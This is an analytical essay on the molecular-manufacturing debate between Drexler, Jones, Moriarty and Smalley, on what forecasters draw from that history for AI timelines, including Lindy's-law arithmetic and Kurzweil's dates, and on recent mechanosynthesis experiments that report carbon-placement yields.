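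Jones first questioned whether the parts would keep their shape. Designers had drawn molecular gears and bearings with software that treats a structure as stable if every atom has its usual number of bonds and none of the bonds is badly distorted. But these parts have strained bonds and a lot of surface, and the atoms on clean surfaces usually rearrange, or "reconstruct", rather than staying where simple models predict. Some small diamond clusters end up with a coating like graphite. Freitas and Merkle answered that most diamond nanocrystals keep their structure if other atoms, typically hydrogen, cap the loose bonds. Jones cited quantum simulations in which properly capped particles 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres across rearranged anyway. In the Nanofactory Collaboration's list, Freitas and Merkle concede that only a very small subset of uncapped surfaces keep their structure and that each proposed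 part needs its own quantum calculation.

Heat makes even a stable part vibrate. Jones agreed that *Nanosystems* handles thermal noise correctly, but Drexler had applied the method to only one design, the tip of a positioning arm. The arm's mounting also vibrates, whereas simulations at the time held the structure at fixed points. An arm on a mount of equal stiffness is half as stiff overall. For the 10-newton-per-metre tip described earlier, this makes an error of one bond length hundreds of thousands of times more likely. Freitas and Merkle accepted the point and called for simulations with moving mounts, both at room temperature and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, which would roughly halve the amplitude of the vibration.

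Friction was the next problem. Tiny silicon machines often fail because their surfaces rub or stick, but proponents expected perfect diamond surfaces in a clean vacuum to slide freely. Jones replied that the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* had proved much too low wherever anyone had compared them with detailed simulations. At this scale, friction turns energy from the intended motion into random vibration whenever bonds stretch too far to behave like ideal springs, and the resulting heat could destabilise the parts. Freitas and Merkle cited superlubricity, a real effect in which two crystal surfaces slide with very little friction because their atoms don't line up. They thought designs could be over 99 percent efficient. Jones doubted that small parts would be stiff enough to benefit, and wanted simulations of actual machinery.

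The machines also need a motor. The one in *Nanosystems* is a Van de Graaff generator run in reverse, driven by charge moving between materials that hold their electrons with different strengths. Jones called the idea ingenious but found only an outline, with no materials specified. Metal contacts would stick together, so the electrons have to jump a gap, and the current falls about tenfold for every tenth of a nanometre added to the gap. A wobble of 0.02 nanometres would change the current by more than half. Freitas and Merkle agreed that the motor needed a detailed design, and suggested replacing the metal with conducting forms of carbon.

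The machine must also take in raw materials and deliver products while keeping its interior free of stray molecules, which would react with exposed parts. Drexler had sketched a selective pump and cited the pumps in cell membranes as evidence that one could work. Jones objected that those pumps work only because they are flexible, and that they can tolerate mistakes. Freitas and Merkle compared the machines to other products that come out of a controlled environment. Jones agreed that a computer chip works in a dusty office, but pointed out that only electrical signals cross its seal. Freitas and Merkle aimed for a valve that excludes oxygen and water with nearly 100 percent efficiency.

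Freitas and Merkle estimate that in a good laboratory vacuum an exposed reactive site lasts about 1,000 seconds before a contaminant hits it. To admit contaminants no faster than that, a device that takes in a million molecules a second could let in only one wrong molecule in a billion, which is a purity of 99.9999999 percent.

Jones's last challenge was to explain how existing technology could lead to molecular manufacturing. Freitas favoured improving scanning probe microscopes until they could build with diamond. Drexler wanted to start with soft machines in water and move gradually to hard ones. Jones considered the two settings incompatible and wrote, "I simply don't see how it could happen". Drexler maintained on his blog that soft and hard machines form a continuum, and mentioned bacteria that glue themselves to mineral grains. Jones knew of living things that use hard materials for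 structure, but none that use them as moving parts of molecular machines. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), he still found the transition completely unclear but thought it impossible to rule out on specific technical grounds. Freitas and Merkle responded on the microscope route with a series of experiments that starts with pulling one hydrogen atom off a surface by force alone and leads, several steps later, to a solid diamond structure.

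They blamed the lack of results on a lack of funding. By their estimate, their work at the company Zyvex had cost about $900,000 between 1999 and 2005, while the US nanotechnology programme was spending about a billion dollars a year on other research. Jones thought few scientists had applied for funds because few believed the idea had any chance. He later put total investment in scanning tunnelling microscopy, a crucial tool for the hard route, at around £1 billion. Slow progress is evidence of difficulty only if people have tried, and that sum overstates the effort. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), the vast majority of such work had gone into sliding atoms and molecules across surfaces, and very little into joining them.

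### Moriarty's objections from the laboratory

Moriarty assessed the proposals as an experimenter who might have to carry them out. His group at the University of Nottingham had spent about a decade manipulating single molecules, and he wrote an eight-page critique of a tool that Freitas had designed for placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. The tool molecule needs a handle so that a microscope can hold it. Freitas proposed to make the handle by growing diamond on the molecule from a gas, in the shape of an upside-down pyramid with the molecule at its point. Moriarty objected that the experiment Freitas cited had grown diamond from seed molecules but had not produced inverted pyramids. Freitas's alternative was to press a broken microscope tip onto the tool molecule, but he called this method inferior because nobody could properly control how many molecules attached, where, or at what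 angle.

Moriarty also applied the fat fingers problem to a particular reaction. A diagram in *Nanosystems* shows two tools meeting at right angles, a few tenths of a nanometre apart, one to loosen a hydrogen atom and the other to pull it away. Sharpened diamond tips of the time had a radius of about 30 nanometres, and Moriarty argued that even one nanometre would be too blunt. In a Soft Machines discussion of the critique, one of Drexler's defenders replied that the diagram describes a mature technology, which can't be judged by present-day tips. That is a fair defence of the diagram, but it doesn't explain how anyone would make the first such tool.

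Moriarty also worried about reliability. In simulations, the Freitas tool placed its carbon atoms correctly about 20 percent of the time. At that rate, ten correct placements in a row would happen about once in ten million attempts. He proposed a test sequence of only seven steps and considered even that far beyond current capability.

When Moriarty challenged a specific reaction, Drexler replied that it was not fundamental and that another would do. Jones summed this up as "if x doesn't work, then we'll just try y". An engineer may reasonably argue like this, and no single failure can refute the plan. But each reaction that designers discard leaves fewer to build with and takes them further from a machine that can build almost anything.

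Experimenters had removed single hydrogen atoms from surfaces with an electric field or a current, but in *Debating Radical Nanotechnology* on Soft Machines, Moriarty denied that this was mechanosynthesis, which requires mechanical force and a precise molecular tool. By that standard, he complained in a remark quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, nobody had done a single experiment. In 2008 a British research council gave him £1.53 million to investigate, as the Nanofactory Collaboration (2008) announced. In May 2026, Cowie, Wong and colleagues (2026) reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had placed two-carbon units at chosen sites on silicon, which is the kind of step the critics had wanted to see.

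### The 2006 review

Two days after *Chemical and Engineering News* published the Drexler–Smalley letters, a US law called for an expert review of whether self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without outside direction, could make materials and devices at the molecular scale. The National Research Council committee concluded that it could, for products of moderate complexity. Simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so the chance of a critical error grows with the number of parts. The committee therefore went beyond its instructions and also considered more elaborate manufacturing systems, including Drexler's.

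The committee found that his technical arguments used accepted scientific knowledge. To make large objects, though, his machines would need very low error rates, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency, and the committee declined to predict these figures with confidence. It was equally unsure about the range of reactions the machines could carry out, which left Smalley's question about the short list open. A model can show that a structure would be stable, but it "does not tell one how to build it", and the tools to build it didn't exist. The committee thought the arguments did not yet amount to a research plan. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory, and suggested that the field define some basic experimental steps. Freitas and Merkle offered their list of challenges as a direct response.

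By then it was clear that neither side could settle the dispute by theoretical argument alone. One working design would prove feasibility, as Freitas and Merkle pointed out, while a proof of impossibility would have to rule out every conceivable design. Jones conceded that none of his objections proved impossibility, but added that something physics permits may still be unlikely.

The two sides also disagreed about the kind of barrier involved. Smalley claimed that a law of nature stood in the way but didn't establish one. Jones and Moriarty described unsolved engineering problems. Freitas and Merkle treated the barrier largely as one of cost, and wrote in 2004 that the schedule depended far more on budgets than on technical difficulty. They noted that the first fully automatic self-copying machine came 45 years after the first hand-operated one. They added the same interval to the early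 1970s, when a microscopic organism was first assembled by hand, and got a possible date of 2015 to 2019 for an assembler or nanofactory. Neither was built, but the work didn't receive large budgets either, so the missed date doesn't show which side was right about the barrier.

Moriarty told GiveWell in 2014 that atomically precise manufacturing was probably feasible in principle for a relatively narrow range of materials, with silicon more promising than diamond. His optimistic view was that researchers might use microscopes to build small solid objects atom by atom in about thirty years, though not in quantity. He said the debate had not changed significantly in a decade.

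## What forecasters conclude from nanotechnology for AI

Writers who compare nanotechnology with AI disagree about the lesson. Philip Ball, a British science writer and longtime editor at *Nature*, thinks the public is falling for the same kind of promise again. Richard Jones, the physicist who posed the six challenges, accepts that AI has advanced enormously but doubts that it will deliver Drexler's machines. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that we should expect a measured trend to continue until someone explains what will stop it. Another view is that nanotechnology succeeded, but in a form that hardly anyone had forecast.

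### The same promises about a different technology

Ball's *Techno-pipe dreams* starts with an article that Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published in *Wired* in 2000. Joy wanted to limit research that might lead to human extinction. His main worry was nanotechnology as *Engines of Creation* described it, with swarms of tiny robots that might escape control and pull everything apart atom by atom. He had also absorbed the book's promises, including very cheap solar power and cures for cancer and the common cold. AI seemed to be making little progress at the time. Ball finds Joy's fears remarkably similar to some Silicon Valley leaders' current warnings about AI, and in the essay's subtitle he urges readers not to "get tricked again".

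Gizmodo's *Remember When Nanotech Was the Next Big Thing* quotes the venture capital firm DFJ calling nanotechnology "the next phase of Moore's Law". Like Drexler in his 2006 letter, DFJ applied the growth record of chips to a field that had no such record.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) questions why anyone trusts the people who make these forecasts. He complains that nobody seemed curious how the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger arrived at a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. He is just as critical of Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, for forecasting that AI could eliminate all disease in about ten years. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he objects to a story in which technical advance is practically a law of nature, which is a fair complaint against anyone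 who extends a trend line without asking what drives it.

Forecasts for nanotechnology and AI use similar language, but that is weak evidence about the technology itself. The nanotechnology forecasts failed because nobody could build the machines, and enthusiasts would have sounded much the same if somebody had. AI developers have working systems to show. Ball himself, in *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived* (2026), calls the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, a milestone. According to his essay, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to produce a 250,000-page document and 17 million lines of code, which the proof-checking program Lean approved. Nobody working on assemblers has ever had a result of that size. The essay's introduction makes the narrower point that finding proofs is only part of mathematics, and that people still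 have to explain what the proofs mean.

The historian Adam Tooze distrusts historical comparisons for another reason. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) writes that people who are uncertain turn to history and come away with a story that ends reassuringly. He doesn't discuss nanotechnology, but comparing AI to it fits this pattern well, since the nanotechnology story ends with the robots never arriving and no harm done. A comforting analogy can still be correct, but people need a better reason to accept it than the comfort it gives.

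### Jones on what AI could build

In *The slow road to digital matter* on Soft Machines, Jones writes that nobody can doubt the huge progress AI has made in the last twenty years, and he doesn't predict that it will stall. He challenges the assumption, common among technologists, that a sufficiently intelligent machine will work out how to build with atoms and so gain control over the physical world.

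Whether that step works depends, in his view, on why molecular manufacturing has progressed so slowly. AI might plausibly speed it up if scientific politics held it back, but it isn't clear that AI would help if Drexler took the wrong lessons from biology. Jones favours the second explanation. Drexler disagrees about AI's usefulness, as the title of his essay *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* makes plain.

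Jones's argument overlooks that a capable AI wouldn't have to use Drexler's designs. If stiff diamond machinery is a mistake, the AI might choose the soft, wet machinery that Jones prefers. The result would be useful molecular technology, but not the nanofactory that people forecast. Developing it would still take laboratory work, which a better designer can reduce but not eliminate.

In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, his review of a book by the astrophysicist Adam Becker, Jones is less dismissive of language models than Becker. He accepts that AI could have a big economic impact, for instance in search, advertising and programming. But he thinks this is still a long way from artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the sense of an "omnipotent universal oracle" that can be asked to fix the climate.

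Jones also agrees with Becker that the meaning of AGI keeps changing. He writes that a decade ago, people on all sides would have assumed that an AGI had agency and some kind of consciousness. Becker quotes a newer working definition, a machine that can reproduce any economically productive activity done by a human, which Jones finds vague and much weaker. The idea of the assembler also changed, from the universal machine of 1986 to a factory of specialised devices. Both changes may reflect clearer thinking, but they make old forecasts harder to judge.

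### The default rule and its arithmetic

Alexander's May 2026 essay collects cases in which forecasters announced too soon that a trend was flattening, including United Nations projections of birth rates, official forecasts of solar power, and a curve fitted to METR's data that new results soon exceeded. The collection is deliberately one-sided, so it can't show how often such forecasts are right.

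In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level has the burden of proof. They should either model the process, including factors such as data centre growth and the pace of algorithmic improvement, or admit that they are treating AI as a black box. If they do the latter, Alexander asks why they don't apply Lindy's law and expect the trend to continue for about as long as it already has.

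He explains the law with a geyser. If a sign says the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, a visitor would be astonished to see it erupt within the hour. If the sign says ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely. The time that has already passed is some evidence of the timescale on which things happen.

The formula takes a few lines to derive. Suppose a forecaster comes across a trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of that life already over, u, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the trend is T years old, its whole life is T/u, which leaves T/u − T years to go. That remainder is shorter than t years whenever u is larger than T/(T + t), so the chance that the trend ends within t years is

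t / (T + t)

With seven years counted from 2019, the usual start of the "scaling era", Alexander's 22 percent for the next two years is 2/(7 + 2). Setting t equal to T gives one half, so the trend has an even chance of lasting another seven years. (Seven years is the median. The average comes out infinite, because the formula leaves room for a few enormously long-lived trends.)

The first problem is choosing the date from which to count. Alexander mentions GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model, as another possible start and dates it to 2017. OpenAI published it in 2018, which would make the two-year figure 20 percent, but other start dates matter far more.

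| Trend counted from | Age in 2026 | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it ends within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, the Dartmouth conference that gave AI its name | 70 years | 3% | 13% |
| 2017, Alexander's earlier start | 9 years | 18% | 53% |
| 2019, start of the scaling era | 7 years | 22% | 59% |
| 2024, the first reasoning models | 2 years | 50% | 83% |

Choosing a row means deciding what counts as a single trend. Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. A forecaster who thinks these models started a new trend will count from 2024 and get even odds of a change within two years, while one who looks at the envelope curve will count from much earlier and expect the trend to last. Like the two people in the airspeed example, they read the same chart differently, and the formula's result depends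 on what each of them assumed.

Alexander describes the law as predicting when a trend "changes shape", so a trend that speeds up also counts as one that "ends". His figures therefore imply at most a 22 percent chance of a slowdown by 2028, and less if AI progress might accelerate because AI helps with its own research.

In the ten-year column, the rule gives the present trend a 41 percent chance of continuing to 2036. Forecasters who extend the trend that far therefore need to justify doing so, as do those who predict a halt. Only short extrapolations can be assumed by default, without further argument.

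Alexander limits the rule to "conditions of true ignorance", which don't fully apply to AI. People know roughly what data centres cost and how fast companies are building them. He reports that forecasters who study these dynamics think the current rate of scaling can continue for another few years, with less certainty after that. Where such knowledge exists, it should replace the rule. The rule also assumes that people ask how long a trend will last at a random moment, but they tend to ask when something about the trend has just caught their attention. The rule is best used as a check on anyone who is very confident about the next year or two without giving a reason.

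### Success in a form nobody forecast

*Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an essay by a writer with a doctorate in nanoscale science, distinguishes a technology from its "metaphor", the picture that sells it to the public. Nanotechnology's metaphor was a tiny machine placing atoms one by one. In 1989, two IBM researchers produced a famous image of this idea by spelling out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Announcing the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, President Clinton quoted the physicist Richard Feynman's question about arranging atoms one by one and promised molecular computers the size of a teardrop. Two years later, a US government agency projected a nanotechnology market of more than $1 trillion by 2015.

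The nanotechnology that reached customers came mostly from chemistry. Television screens began using quantum dots, which are crystals a few nanometres across whose colour depends on their size. The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 used lipid nanoparticles, tiny fatty capsules, to carry the mRNA into people's cells. Neither technology needed a molecular assembler.

The essayist thinks nanotechnology outlasted the popular picture of tiny machines for three reasons. The productive research didn't depend on that picture, companies could sell the results under other names, and the US government kept funding the field, spending a little over $45 billion from 2001 onwards. AI looks more exposed on each count. ChatGPT is both the dramatic demonstration and the product. The claim that machines can think is in the field's name, so it would be hard to drop. AI also has at least ten times as much money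 behind it, by the essayist's estimate, and most of that is private, although some comes from established technology giants that can absorb losses. If the public stopped believing in AGI, the essayist expects a "violent repricing", which AI could survive as a useful technology.

This history is right about the public picture but defines success too broadly. The essayist also lists computer chips among nanotechnology's successes, though chipmakers had been shrinking transistors for decades before Clinton's speech. A forecast of nanotechnology could hardly have failed under that definition. A similarly broad definition would count a forecast of AGI as correct if AI only made office work faster, even though anyone who had planned for machines that could run a research programme would have been wrong about what mattered to them.

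The distinction is still useful for interpreting a trend, because one can continue upward for years without ever producing the machine that people expected from it.

### Kurzweil's two dates

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast full molecular nanotechnology around 2025 and strong AI, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, around 2029. These forecasts allow a closer comparison than any of these essays. Because he gave both dates in the same sentence, they are also a better test than the thirty-year promise of assemblers that Bayesian Investor's *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022) attributes to Drexler, whose own wording was looser.

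The first date has passed. Jones sees "close to zero progress" towards Drexler's version of nanotechnology, and even the carbon-placement experiments of 2026 are far from a factory. Kurzweil has moved the date. In his 2024 book, people master atom-by-atom placement around the 2030s, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*. He has not needed to revise his AI forecast. He told Science Friday that in 1999 he first gave 2029 as the date when a computer would pass the Turing test (holding a conversation that people can't tell from a human's) and be able to do anything a human can. That forecast may still fail, but in 2026 it looks much more likely to come true than the nanotechnology forecast did three years before its date.

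Alexander's rule would have ranked the two the other way round, with the assembler more likely. The rule gives something people have awaited for w years a t/(w + t) chance of arriving in the next t years. In 2005 people had been waiting 24 years for an assembler, counting from Drexler's first paper, and 49 years for human-level AI, counting from the Dartmouth conference. An assembler therefore had a 20/(24 + 20), or 45 percent, chance of arriving by 2025, and human-level AI had a 24/(49 + 24), or 33 percent, chance of arriving by 2029. One pair of forecasts can't refute a rule about averages, but it shows how much a rule based only on waiting time leaves out.

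Kurzweil also wrongly expected nanotechnology to help bring about strong AI, by supplying the computing hardware and by sending nanobots to scan the brain in enough detail for engineers to copy it. Developers instead trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, using descendants of ordinary silicon chips. If strong AI arrives in 2029, as he predicted, it will have been developed largely in a different way from the one he described.

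His forecasts for nanobots and AI both relied on trends in related quantities. He wrote that nanobots would be feasible within about twenty-five years "based on miniaturization and cost-reduction trends". For AI, he cited the price-performance of computing, which by his count was doubling every year. Conventional miniaturization brought nobody much closer to a machine that bonds molecules by pressing them together, whereas more computing power did improve AI models, in the regular way that scaling laws describe. A trend in a related quantity is informative when that quantity limits the technology's progress. In 2005, knowing which trend met that condition would have required a good theory of both fields.

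### Claimed differences between the two fields

AI has a measured record of progress, in series such as the time horizon, and the assembler never had one. This is the obvious reply to Ball, but it works only if the AI series track the abilities that people are forecasting. Kurzweil's miniaturisation trend was also a real measurement, but not of progress towards an assembler. Similarly, a model's time horizon on software tasks could keep doubling while its value in a biology laboratory barely changes.

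AI also earns money before it reaches superintelligence, whereas a partly developed molecular assembler has no buyers. Kurzweil quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 1997 that "enormous economic payoffs" accompany every step towards superintelligence. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. Some of that revenue may come from AI developers spending their investors' money, in which case it is weaker evidence of demand from final customers. To cover the cost of the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64 percent a year, or about 2.7-fold in all.

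Warren and Gildea also report that three in four earlier booms that needed large-scale construction ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. A bust need not stop a technology. Bicycles improved after shares in British bicycle makers crashed in the 1890s, but US nuclear power, another of their examples, never regained its early pace of construction. For AI, the issue is whether revenue from each generation of models can pay for a more expensive successor, and whether investors will wait if it can't.

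Experiments are much faster in software than in atom-by-atom construction. The IBM researchers took 22 hours to place their 35 atoms, or about 38 minutes each. At that pace, a billion-atom assembler would take more than 70,000 years to build. AI developers can run many experiments in parallel, and in mathematics a program such as Lean can check the result without a human reader. It is unclear how much of what people want from AI can be checked as easily. Jones gives the example of neurodegenerative diseases of ageing, where he thinks fast engineering has not been enough and researchers still need to understand messy biology. Trials of treatments also have to run long enough for patients to get better or worse.

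The existence proof is the weakest of the claimed differences between nanotechnology and AI, because both fields have one. Living cells show that molecular machines are possible, but not that hard, dry ones would work. Similarly, the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but not that training neural networks on text and automatically graded problems will produce it. AI models that prove theorems have removed some of the doubt about this training, but the brain's example can't show whether it will also produce the abilities these models still lack.

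## What experiments have shown about building atom by atom

Experimenters first positioned single atoms in 1989. In 2026 a company in Ottawa used a specially designed molecule to bond carbon to silicon at chosen sites, and succeeded in more than nine attempts out of ten. Drexler and Smalley had no such success rates when they argued about the chemistry in 2003. The new results settle part of their argument, but the success rates are still far too low for a factory.

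### Moving atoms with a needle

Nearly all of this work uses the scanning tunnelling microscope. Electrons cross the gap between its needle and the surface, and the strength of the current shows how wide the gap is. Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer spelled out IBM's name by pulling xenon atoms across a nickel crystal at very low temperature, according to Chemistry World. Xenon hardly bonds to anything, so the atoms stayed in place only because the metal was so cold.

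Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois worked with much stronger bonds in the 1990s. *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), the chapter of the National Research Council's review that covers Drexler's ideas, describes the method. The group covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen atoms and used a current from the needle to knock off chosen ones. Each gap exposes a silicon atom with an unused bond, called a dangling bond, where other molecules can react. The pattern survives at room temperature. By 2004 an Australian team had used the method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected places in a silicon crystal.

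This method has placed only a few elements precisely, including phosphorus and arsenic, because the molecules that fill the gaps arrive as a gas and land at random angles.

Hla, Bartels and colleagues (2000), in *Inducing All Steps of a Chemical Reaction with the Scanning Tunneling Microscope*, carried out a complete reaction on individual molecules. They used electrons from the microscope's tip to split iodine off two molecules of iodobenzene, dragged the remaining carbon rings together, and used more electrons to join them. The tip moved the molecules, but electric current broke and made the bonds, which Drexler had proposed doing with mechanical force.

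The National Research Council also extrapolated from chip scaling, starting with the 90-nanometre features that factories routinely made in 2006. The committee calculated that if the minimum width kept halving every five years, industry would be patterning at the scale of atoms in about 40 years. (Eight halvings of 90 nanometres give 0.35 nanometres, the width of an atom or two.) The committee added that silicon transistors stop working near that size, so the reason to keep shrinking them might disappear first.

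### The microscope turned upside down

Researchers usually don't know exactly which atoms are at the end of a microscope's needle, and touching the surface can rearrange them. This is a minor problem for imaging but a much bigger one for chemistry, where the needle's atoms are one of the reactants. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by swapping the roles of needle and surface. The paper has sixty authors, all from CBN Nano Technologies, including Freitas and Merkle.

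The team etched a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall and heated it to 1,200 °C for five minutes, which blunted the point into a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across. They then scattered tall molecules on a second piece of silicon. When the blunt pyramid passes over an upright molecule, the molecule acts as the needle, and the picture shows the top of the pyramid, which is also the building site. After a reaction, the researchers move the pyramid to another molecule, which gives them a fresh tool and a second view of the result.

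The tool molecule has a rigid cage at its centre, mostly carbon with one germanium atom. Three legs anchor it to the silicon. Two carbon atoms sit on top, attached to the germanium and capped with an iodine atom. Raising the voltage removes the iodine and leaves a very reactive carbon end.

For their first test, Barrera and colleagues covered the pyramid's top with hydrogen and lined up a tool with one of the hydrogen atoms. They set the voltage to zero and brought the surfaces together, going 0.05 nanometres deeper on each approach until something changed. The tool removed the hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. The team calculated that the atom at first faces an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts. That is roughly 3,000 times the thermal energy available at 4.4 kelvin (a few degrees above absolute zero), so heat can't have moved the atom over the barrier. The barrier shrinks to nothing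 as the surfaces get closer.

This is what Drexler meant by letting force do the work of heat. It also meets Moriarty's strict definition of mechanosynthesis.

### Carbon at chosen sites

In May 2026, Cowie and colleagues used the same tool to add atoms. They worked at 4 kelvin on hydrogen-covered silicon, whose atoms form rows with troughs between them. First they used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough, leaving a pair of dangling bonds. Then they removed the iodine from the tool at a spot some distance from the pair, positioned the tool at the pair and switched off the voltage.

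When the surfaces approach each other, the outer carbon atom bonds to one of the exposed silicon atoms. As they separate, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the two-carbon unit stays on the silicon. It then folds across the trough and attaches to the second dangling bond. Only the preparation still relies on electricity.

The team repeated this with fresh tools to place nine two-carbon units, 18 atoms in all, in an X. They also placed a second unit on top of one already there, forming a carbon-carbon bond and a chain of four carbon atoms. A longer sequence produced two such chains side by side.

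| Step | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the first two-carbon unit | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second unit beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one unit to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other unit to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplied together, these yields give about a 70 percent chance of completing all four steps without an error. The last step may have a lower yield because the site is crowded, though with only 32 attempts, the difference could partly be chance. That step produced the only unwanted carbon structure that appeared repeatedly, and the team suspects that the tool or the new chain sometimes bonds to the neighbouring chain instead. Of the 24 failures across all four steps, nine occurred when the tool pulled off a nearby hydrogen atom, and eleven left unexplained features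 that each appeared only once.

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, a companion paper by Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), shows that the outcome depends heavily on how the site is prepared. The team tried the same tool on bare silicon, without the protective hydrogen. It left carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 percent. Often it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. They then replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which holds the two-carbon unit more tightly, and shortened its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom every time, in 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. A run of 163 successes is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2 percent. The team used the new tool to remove about ten atoms in an L-shaped pattern.

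Some caution is warranted, partly because the researchers identify their products by comparing microscope images with simulated ones, and the images alone can't show exactly how the atoms are bonded. For the four-carbon chain, the simulated image has a detail that the real one lacks, which the team attributes to limited resolution. Blue and colleagues also disclose patents and a commercial interest, and the underlying data are not public. The three papers support one another, but they all come from one company, so replication by another laboratory would add more than a fourth paper from the same company.

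### What a 93 percent yield allows

If each step works 93 percent of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance of getting n steps right in a row is 0.93^n. That chance is 52 percent for nine steps, the number the X required, and 0.07 percent, or about one in 1,400, for a hundred steps.

In *Nanosystems*, Drexler claimed reliability comparable to that of digital switching, which is far higher than experiments have achieved. A part made in a billion steps needs an error rate of about one in a billion. The present failure rate is about 7%, some 70 million times that.

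Detecting and repairing mistakes changes these odds a great deal. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability s and does permanent damage with probability d, and that after any other failure the researchers can restore the site and try again. They keep going until the step succeeds or the damage is permanent, so the step eventually succeeds with probability

s / (s + d)

With s at 93 percent, the chance of a flawless structure depends on how many of the failures they can repair.

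| Failures repaired | 9 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 0.07% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 93% | 47% | 0.06% |
| 99% | 99% | 93% | 47% |

Retrying adds little work, since a hundred successful steps would take about 108 attempts. Repair is the difficult part. The inverted microscope makes inspection easy, and Blue and colleagues have shown one simple repair, using another tool to pick up a silicon atom that had come loose and stayed on the surface. Removing a misplaced carbon unit would probably be harder, because strong bonds hold it and the team has not yet shown a tool that can do it. Even so, structures of a few hundred steps no longer seem implausible. For a billion steps, repairs would have to fix all but about one failure in 75 million.

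A person can't supervise that many operations, so automation matters too. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have built an AI system that manipulates individual molecules. Such a system could take over much of the aiming and checking, though it would not add new reactions by itself.

### Speed and the weight of the machine

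A 2-kilogram microscope that placed ten carbon atoms a second would be over 20,000 times faster than Eigler and Schweizer were at placing xenon atoms. Two kilograms of carbon contain about 10^26 atoms, so the microscope would need about 10^25 seconds to place its own mass. That is about 3 × 10^17 years, or more than 20 million times the age of the universe. With a million needles working at once in the same 2 kilograms, it would still take about 300 billion years.

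Almost all of this time is due to the microscope's mass. At the same ten atoms a second, a device made of 100 million atoms could place its own mass in about four months. At the million a second that Drexler assumes, it would take less than two minutes. Making today's microscopes faster, or building more of them, would therefore not bring a nanofactory close. The entire machine has to shrink, including the parts that move and steer the tool, and none of the CBN experiments involves this. Each tool molecule also carries a single carbon unit and works only once, whereas a factory would need to reload its tools millions of times.

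The comparison is misleading for products that need only a few precisely placed atoms, because a customer might be willing to wait a week for a few hundred of them. The US Department of Energy's *A Radical Tool for 3D Atomically Precise Sculpting* describes another attempt at mechanosynthesis and predicts that the first sales will be in electronics for quantum computing.

The field's rate of progress is also hard to measure. The number of atoms placed in one pattern is a poor guide, because it fell from 35 xenon atoms in 1989 to 18 carbon atoms in 2026 even though the later experiment was far more difficult. Yield would be a better measure, but experimenters have reported it for too few reactions to fit a trend, and most of those figures come from the same laboratory within six months.

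### Which objections the results answer

Smalley's fat fingers objection looks weaker after these experiments, because the CBN tool controls one end of one molecule and the hydrogen layer keeps most of the surrounding silicon from reacting. His sticky fingers objection identified a real problem, but one with a practical solution. The bonds on either side of the carbon unit are almost equally strong by calculation, and the tool often failed to release the unit on bare silicon but nearly always released it on the prepared site. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an essay on a cryonics website, concludes that both objections describe design problems rather than fundamental limits. Cryonicists have a stake in molecular repair, but the conclusion is right for these reactions.

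The tools in these experiments worked in a vacuum near absolute zero, without water or enzymes. The experiments therefore also refute the claim that a precise molecular tool must work in a liquid.

Nobody yet knows how short Smalley's list of usable reactions will be. The list now includes removing hydrogen, removing silicon, adding carbon to silicon and adding carbon to carbon, all on silicon. The longest continuous piece of carbon made this way has four atoms, so nobody has yet built even a small piece of diamond with this method. According to Biostasis, the company's next experiments involve carbon units that carry hydrogen. The two ends of each unit differ, so the tool would have to control which way round it goes.

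The results also remove some of Moriarty's practical objections. He had doubted that anyone could attach a tool molecule to a handle or make a tip sharp enough to use it. In the inverted microscope, the tool stands on a flat surface and the blunt side is the workpiece, so neither is needed. The nine-unit X goes beyond the seven-step sequence he considered far out of reach, though that sequence was for diamond.

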